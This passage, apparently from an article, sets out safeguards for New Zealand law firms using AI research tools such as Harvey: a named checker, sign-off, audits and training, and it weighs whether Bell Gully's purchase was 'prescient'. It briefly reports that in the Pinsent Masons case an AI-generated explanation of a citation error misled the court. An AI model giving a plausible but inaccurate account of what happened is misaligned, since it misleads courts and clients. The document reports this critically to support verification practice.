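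| Finding cases and statutes | Allowed as a starting point, with a New Zealand source selected | Open each authority in a separate database |
| Drafting anything for a court | Allowed if the supervisor knows | A named person checks every authority |
| Explaining an error to a court | Not allowed | A partner finds out what happened from the records |

The last rule comes from the Pinsent Masons case. A language model can generate a plausible reason for a mistake, but its output is not a reliable account of what the people involved were thinking. The second letter did more damage than the first because it gave the court an incorrect explanation.

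Law firms also need a rule for free public chatbots. A firm could allow them for general questions that include no client information, but its lawyers would need to check any case a chatbot mentions, as they would one from Harvey.

#### Training

Supervisors need training as much as the people who use the tool every day. The New Zealand Law Society recommends regular sessions on ethics, privacy and cybersecurity as well as the technology. At Sullivan & Cromwell, lawyers had to finish their training before getting access to AI tools, but false citations still reached the court. A firm could test what lawyers have learned, rather than just record attendance, by giving them a draft that contains one invented case, one mismatched citation and one misattributed proposition and seeing who finds all three.

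For lawyers in smaller practices, the New Zealand Law Society's *AI Hub* lists recorded webinars, including sessions for family and property lawyers. *A protocol for accuracy, authority and accountability*, by Crossland and Dalziel, gives guidance on safeguards against false authorities.

#### The named checker

One person should be responsible for checking the authorities in each document, and the file should record that person's name. At Pinsent Masons the partner and the senior associate both reviewed the letter, but neither looked up the rule. Two reviewers can be worse than one if each relies on the other. The checker should work from a list of every authority, including those a colleague says came from an ordinary search or an old file.

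Whoever prepares a draft should tell the checker which parts involved AI. This helps the checker decide where to start, but what gets checked must not depend on it, because people forget to mention AI use and some don't realise they have used it.

#### Sign-off

The lawyer responsible for signing the document should see the completed check record before signing. They don't need to repeat the whole check, but opening two or three of the most important authorities takes a few minutes and would have exposed the invented rule at Pinsent Masons.

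Holden advises firms to keep the AI drafts alongside the final version so they can show what a person reviewed. As the Pinsent Masons case shows, the chats are worth keeping too. The chats may contain confidential material, so firms should store them as securely as the rest of the client's file.

The firm also needs a rule for when a court or opponent questions a citation. The query should go straight to a partner, preferably one who did not work on the document, and nobody should reply until that partner knows where the citation came from.

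#### Audit

An audit tests whether people follow the rules under deadline pressure. Someone outside the team rechecks every authority in a random sample of the firm's filed documents. If 5% of the firm's documents contained a false citation, a sample of 20 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. A small firm might need a year to file 20 documents, but even a few can reveal that records of checks are missing.

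If an audit finds an error in a filed document, the firm has an immediate duty to correct it. Some partners may therefore prefer not to audit, but an opponent or a judge could still find the error later. The firm should also record mistakes that its checkers catch before filing, because these show whether the tool is getting better or worse.

A sole practitioner can follow most of these stages but has no colleague to check their work. They can use the Law Society's citation-checking service instead, and members in small firms can buy a LexisNexis AI research package at a reduced price. Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability* observes that many smaller firms have turned to free AI tools, which are even riskier than the specialised systems large firms use.

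### Did the warning make the purchase look "prescient"?

Bell Gully made its purchase in July 2025, more than six months before the Supreme Court's warning in *Jones*. LawFuel argued in its headline that the warning had made the purchase look "prescient", but trouble with AI citations was already easy to predict. The judiciary had warned lawyers about invented cases in December 2023, the Court of Appeal had noted some in *Wikeley* in 2024, and the English judgment in *Ayinde* had come out in June 2025.

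Bell Gully spoke of Harvey in terms of better results for clients and investment in its people, not as a way to avoid false citations. The Court's warning arose from a man without a lawyer, who could not have used the firm's tool, and nobody identified the program he did use. The Court did not compare free chatbots with specialist products. The duty to cite correctly applies equally to cases from Harvey and from ChatGPT.

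The best argument for LawFuel's view is that, without an approved tool, some lawyers would probably use free chatbots secretly and put client information into them. A firm that provides a secure tool can train people to use it, keep records and connect it to real judgments, which should reduce the number of invented cases. The Upper Tribunal said specialist legal software was of "enormous benefit" for properly focused research, and aimed its warnings mainly at non-specialist AI. A firm that started using such a tool in 2025 also had time to work out its rules before the Supreme Court issued its warning.

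This is a good reason to buy a specialist tool, but the benefit depends on what the tool can search and how people use it. Harvey's New Zealand court decisions were still in beta three weeks before the Court decided *Jones*, and the Wolters Kluwer source came two months after the decision. At Pinsent Masons, the firm itself had provided the program, and nobody acted on its warnings to check the rule.

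Bell Gully could support the claim by publishing how many false citations its checkers find in Harvey's work and how many they miss. Without those figures, the purchase shows that the firm rightly expected lawyers to use AI, but not that its court documents are more accurate than anyone else's.
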